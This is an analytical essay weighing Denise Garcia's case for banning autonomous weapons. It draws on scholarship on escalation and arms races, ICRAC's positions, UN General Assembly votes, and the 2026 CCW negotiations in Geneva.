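Leaders hesitate to go to war partly because their own soldiers may die. Autonomous weapons put fewer soldiers at risk, so Garcia expects leaders to use force more readily. She wrote in 2016 that scholars were "unanimous" about this, which is an overstatement. She cites an article about remotely piloted drones, which already keep the attacker's crew out of danger. Her argument works only if autonomy makes leaders more willing to use force than those drones already do.

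Autonomy may let an army launch more drones, since it doesn't need a pilot for each one, and jamming the radio link will not stop them. Kramer reports that drone pilots in Ukraine have become prime targets, which gives both sides a reason to do without them. But these are reasons to change how an army fights a war already under way. Neither Zaporizhzhia nor anything else Garcia cites shows a government starting a war because it had autonomous weapons.

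Her argument about escalation is better supported, although it too is mostly a forecast. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe two ways AI could draw states into a conflict. In the first, uncrewed submarines or aircraft from rival countries might react to each other in ways nobody planned, or a system might respond to a cyber attack automatically. In the second, leaders might rely on software that predicts what an enemy will do, and trust it too much because it writes like a person who has thought about the question. Erskine and Miller admit that part of this is speculative. They also call the problem a regulatory blind spot, since negotiators have concentrated on weapons and paid little attention to the decision to go to war.

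Garcia fears false alarms involving nuclear weapons, and she also warns that AI could undermine "second-strike confidence", a state's belief that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. A government that loses this confidence has a reason to fire early in a crisis.

James Fearon, a political scientist, gives grounds for doubt in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that even artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, would not make a disarming first strike reliable, because the attacker could never rehearse it and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Garcia's best reply probably comes from Karl Mueller, another contributor, who argues that leaders act on what they believe, so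 a government that merely fears such a strike may attack first.

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States did so in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in November 2024. These commitments address the risk of a computer launching missiles by itself, which hardly any government wanted, but they don't improve the quality of the warning a president reads before deciding.

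### Is there an arms race to stop?

Garcia's Cold War comparison is also an argument about money. In *Artificial Intelligence Wars*, a response to the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, Garcia (2021) objected that governments had paid for nuclear weapons they could not use and later dismantled most of them. She argued that a new race would take money away from dealing with more urgent dangers, such as climate disasters and the next pandemic, when COVID-19 had by her figure already cost the world 10 trillion dollars. She therefore wanted Washington to lead in writing common rules.

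Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, denies that there is an AI arms race. In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and that countries would compete to adopt it regardless of what their militaries did. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he noted that AI accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. At that level, ending military spending on AI would free little money for the climate.

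The Cold War comparison has another weakness on cost. Nuclear warheads were expensive and governments did not dare to use them after 1945, whereas the computer in the Molniya drones costs a few hundred dollars and armies are using such weapons now. This weakens Garcia's claim about waste but supports her claim about urgency, because many more states and armed groups can afford a cheap weapon.

Scharre shares much of her worry about safety. He warns that governments that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing and deploy unreliable systems, and that faster wars may be harder to control and end. They disagree mainly about whether to call the competition a race. Erskine and Miller describe American technology companies using talk of a race with China to argue against regulation. OpenAI, for example, said the race would be "effectively over" if American firms could not train on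 copyrighted material. Garcia uses the term in her book's title to argue for restraint, but she may be reinforcing an idea that others use to oppose regulation.

A more substantial disagreement is over speed. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the 2025 collection that competition is already making companies careless about safety. Sarah Kreps suggests in the same collection that a fast and open race could be safer than a slow one, because the danger lies in the long period when nobody knows what a rival can do. Garcia blames both speed and secrecy. If Kreps is right, the remedy for secrecy is openness, and slowing down could prolong the danger.

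### Is a ban the right tool?

Anthony King's book *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) offers a different kind of objection, that armies mostly use AI to help people decide and seldom to replace them. Nimra Javed, who reviewed it for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that King's cases include the American Project Maven and the Israeli targeting systems Gospel and Lavender, and that he finds people in control of each. The book appeared before the Zaporizhzhia strike, which shows that autonomous attacks now happen, but a strike by an experimental drone doesn't refute his general claim.

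Decision support systems, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover, also appear to have been deadlier so far than autonomous weapons. Moffett writes that one such system, Lavender, reportedly produced a database of about 37,000 potential human targets in Gaza. On 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the US-Israeli operation against Iran, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 156 people, most of them children. A US inquiry found that targeting data still marked the school as part of a military compound from which it had been separated years earlier. Officials blamed the old data rather than the technology.

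Garcia's standard of meaningful human control might have saved the school, because it requires the attacker to have full information about the target area. A rule that required only a human in the loop would not have saved it. Her case would be stronger if she applied her standard to every strike that software helps to plan, even when a person gives the final approval.

The remaining objection is that traditional arms control fits AI badly. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Kreps, place AI in a "dead zone". They argue that military and civilian versions look alike, so cheating is easy, and that both are so deeply embedded in armies and economies that thorough inspections would expose secrets no government wants to share. Nvidia's module illustrates the problem, since the company says it does not sell the product in Russia and cannot track it through resellers.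 Vaynman and Volpe instead propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring distinct hardware, and reward firms that took part.

Their objection is strongest against limits on what states may develop or own. Garcia's ban concerns what states do, which investigators in Zaporizhzhia could work out afterwards from a missing antenna and an unencrypted computer. But an army with something to hide would encrypt the computer, making its actions harder to establish.

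## How does her program connect to ICRAC and the UN talks, and what have they achieved?

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann, and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded ICRAC in 2009, when few governments had considered autonomous weapons. ICRAC later helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots. ICRAC's members mostly supply legal, technical and ethical arguments, while the campaign lobbies governments and keeps a public record of each government's position.

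As a scholar, Garcia served as ICRAC's vice-chair, advised diplomats and argued in her writing for a treaty. She says she helped shape one diplomatic text, the 2024 Blueprint for Action, which does not ban anything. UN votes on autonomous weapons are therefore evidence of the cause's progress, but not of her contribution to it.

### Where ICRAC draws the line

In May 2025 Asaro, who chairs ICRAC, made two statements at UN consultations in New York. In *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*, Asaro (2025) accepted that a machine may select targets by itself, but only if they are military by nature, such as army vehicles and installations, and people can supervise the weapon safely. He rejected automated attacks on people. He also rejected automated attacks on civilian objects, even when an enemy is using them for military purposes and the law would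 allow an army to attack them.

His reason is that an attack on a civilian object requires someone to weigh the object's military value against its value to the people who depend on it. Those values are not numerical, so any numbers a programmer assigns to them are arbitrary. For attacks on people, he distinguishes between destroying a tank, which removes a threat although the crew may die, and building a machine to find and kill a human being.

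This is more precise than Garcia's 2016 formula, which forbids armies to delegate the authority to kill but leaves unclear whether a weapon that hunts crewed tanks would break the rule. ICRAC would allow that weapon under supervision. Its position would rule out the Zaporizhzhia strike, because propane tanks at a petrol station are civilian objects. The position is weakest on tank crews, because Asaro says that any life lost by an algorithm's decision is "taken arbitrarily", and that would seem to apply to soldiers inside a tank that an algorithm chose.

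Asaro (2025), in *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*, added that nobody has reliable methods for verifying such systems. Each major update may break something that worked before, so the army has to test the weapon again. He also warned about software that lists targets faster than people can check them. That is a problem with decision support systems, but he asked for binding limits on autonomous weapons as the remedy, a mismatch that Garcia's program shares.

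### Voluntary principles at the REAIM summits

Garcia's 2025 essay covers diplomacy at the CCW, the UN General Assembly and the REAIM summits. Her own role is clearest in REAIM. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed its Blueprint for Action in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. The blueprint covers military AI in general, including decision support systems.

Support fell at the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing declaration, and the United States and China did not. *Responsible by Design*, the report that Garcia's fellow commissioners published between the two summits, is expert advice that governments are free to ignore. The summit in Spain suggests that making principles voluntary doesn't guarantee wide support, even though this is supposed to make them easy for major powers to accept.

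### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly votes on a disarmament resolution twice, first in its First Committee, where every UN member can vote, and some weeks later in the full Assembly, or plenary. The totals differ partly because some delegations miss one of the votes. On 5 November 2024 the committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) gives the plenary result of 2 December as 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the higher total to five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, that voted yes only in the plenary.

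Support has barely changed in four years, but mixing plenary and committee votes can produce a false trend. The plenary total rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, while the committee total fell from 164 to 161. The next committee vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports a committee vote of 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, on 29 October 2026.

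The resolutions became more demanding, however. The 2024 resolution set up the New York consultations where Asaro spoke, the first Assembly-mandated consultations on this subject open to every state. In the 2025 resolution, states asked the CCW to finish drafting the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, and in the 2026 resolution they called on it to "advance to negotiations". Keeping the support of about 160 governments while asking for more is a modest achievement for the campaign.

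The opposition changed more. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 resolution, which Russia's delegate said pursued "an unacceptable goal" (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2024). By October 2026 the United States and Israel had joined them. For a treaty meant to restrain advanced armed forces, losing US support may matter more than gaining the support of a dozen smaller states. These resolutions cannot force a state to negotiate or give up a weapon.

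Public opinion seems to favour a treaty too. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one, 94 per cent of British respondents wanted an international treaty to control AI weapons, Løvold reported. The survey is better evidence of public conscience than the open letters Garcia relied on, but some people who want to "control" AI weapons may not want to ban them.

### What the expert group agreed

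States did not ask the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" until 2023. That phrase left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a set of guidelines. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote the draft, known as the "rolling text". In March 2026 he told Reuters (2026) that if states waited, "we will be overtaken by technological developments."

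Support for negotiating on the basis of his text grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, 76 countries did, 70 of them parties to the CCW, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring team. The team also counted 130 states in favour of some kind of legally binding instrument. That figure must include states outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties, several of them opposed.

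The most active delegations are more evenly divided than these totals suggest. Automated Decision Research found that 26 countries spoke five or more times at the March 2026 session. Thirteen supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. Many of the other supporters had signed a joint statement or belonged to a regional group that issued one, which takes less commitment than defending a text line by line against Russia and the United States.

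On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. The following week, in den Bosch summarized the report at a preparatory meeting, of which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system and affirms that IHL applies to such systems. It calls for human judgment and control, and for measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Users must also be able to understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances.

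In den Bosch called this "a monumental result". Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental last-minute changes, including the removal of important paragraphs. The text begins to define meaningful human control, but it is not binding, and in den Bosch presented it as one step in a longer process.

### Why Russia and the United States objected

At the same meeting, Russia's delegate said that existing law, including IHL, already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. He argued that such weapons can reduce the harm from attacks. He also called human control important for compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. That would let a government call almost any arrangement human control, which is the vagueness that Garcia wants a treaty to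 remove.

He added that discussing it in other forums would be "counterproductive". In 2025 Russia had said that it was up to the expert group to balance humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. Russia also has a veto in the group, which helps explain why it prefers that forum.

American officials have said less in public. In a 2025 statement, the United States called the group "the best forum for multilateral work" on these weapons and promised to keep developing "shared understandings" in it. Reuters reported that the United States, like Russia, opposes a new binding instrument because it thinks existing law is enough. Before the November conference, a State Department spokesman declined to comment on the proposed negotiations.

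China and the United Kingdom took positions in between, neither calling for a treaty nor repeating Russia's claim that new prohibitions were unnecessary. At the preparatory meeting, China supported "continuous development of rules" and wanted a next mandate that every state could accept. The United Kingdom welcomed the report and wanted a new mandate that built on it.

### Five days in Geneva

The Review Conference of November 2026 had to decide what the expert group should do next. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft binding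 protocol by 2028.

Stop Killer Robots wanted the one-year deadline. That August, it had argued that more than a decade of discussion had given governments enough common ground to negotiate new law (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The campaign also said that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

A dispute over observers' speaking rights nearly stalled the conference before it reached the subject. The European Union, which attends as an observer, had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day and that the chair stop all of them if any state complained that one had been political. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Ireland called this "a prospective veto" and that the United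 States also objected. The dispute had kept two smaller CCW meetings from adopting an agenda the week before, and on Monday 16 November Russia blocked the conference's agenda too.

Once the talks began, the treaty's supporters were in the majority. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reported that UN secretary-general António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the decision required consensus, and the wording grew steadily weaker over the next two days.

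| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

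Most of this sequence comes from Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold openly favours a treaty, and because the discussions were closed, his account of who objected to what depends on what delegates told him. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. It then rejected both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, confirmed to AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026) that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

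The change of verb may matter less than it seems. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty five years later. But that resolution specified a convention, while the Geneva text refers only to "an instrument", which could turn out to be voluntary guidelines. The Geneva text also keeps the consensus rule, so any state can block anything stronger.

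Løvold called the result a failure, and Elke Schwarz, one of ICRAC's vice-chairs, called it a "damp squib outcome". By the campaign's own test, states should have rejected it. AFP, however, described it as opening a path towards an agreement. The new mandate goes a little further than the last one, since the experts must now produce an instrument over two years and not just its elements. Thöni expects them to work out which weapons IHL already forbids and which ones states can regulate. That would be useful, but it falls well short of what Schialer proposed.

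### A treaty made outside the CCW

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, a route campaigners have used twice. In May 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited governments to return in 14 months to sign a ban, and 122 did so in December 1997. In November 2006 the CCW failed to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway began separate talks the following February, and 107 states adopted a ban in May 2008. The rules for both sets of outside talks allowed a two-thirds majority to settle disputes.

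Løvold reported that just before the Geneva conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" on this model. The count of 130 states suggests such a conference would be well attended. It could probably also produce stronger rules than the CCW, because governments that reject any prohibition could not veto the text.

Garcia's warning that major military powers may not take part applies to both precedents, since the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The cluster munition ban still had some influence in countries that hadn't joined. Textron, the last American manufacturer of the weapon, stopped making it in 2016 as orders fell and political pressure grew. But in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions from its stockpile to Ukraine, and in 2025 Lithuania withdrew from the treaty. The problem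 is more serious for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Although 122 states voted for the text, no nuclear-armed state has joined.

Autonomous weapons probably fall somewhere between these cases. They matter more to the largest armed forces than landmines did, but many governments do not yet depend on them, so a ban could still influence what those governments buy. Ukraine would find it hard to join while Russia attacks it with such drones. A treaty without the major powers could advance one part of Garcia's program by making it shameful to let a machine choose whom to kill, but it would do little for the other part, which is to slow the competition between Washington, Beijing and Moscow that she considers the greatest danger. Supporters can pursue such a treaty while still attending the CCW talks, and they have less to lose by trying after November.

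The largest powers have so far preferred to deal with each other directly. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. "Involved" is also a low standard, since an officer with ten seconds to approve a strike would meet it.
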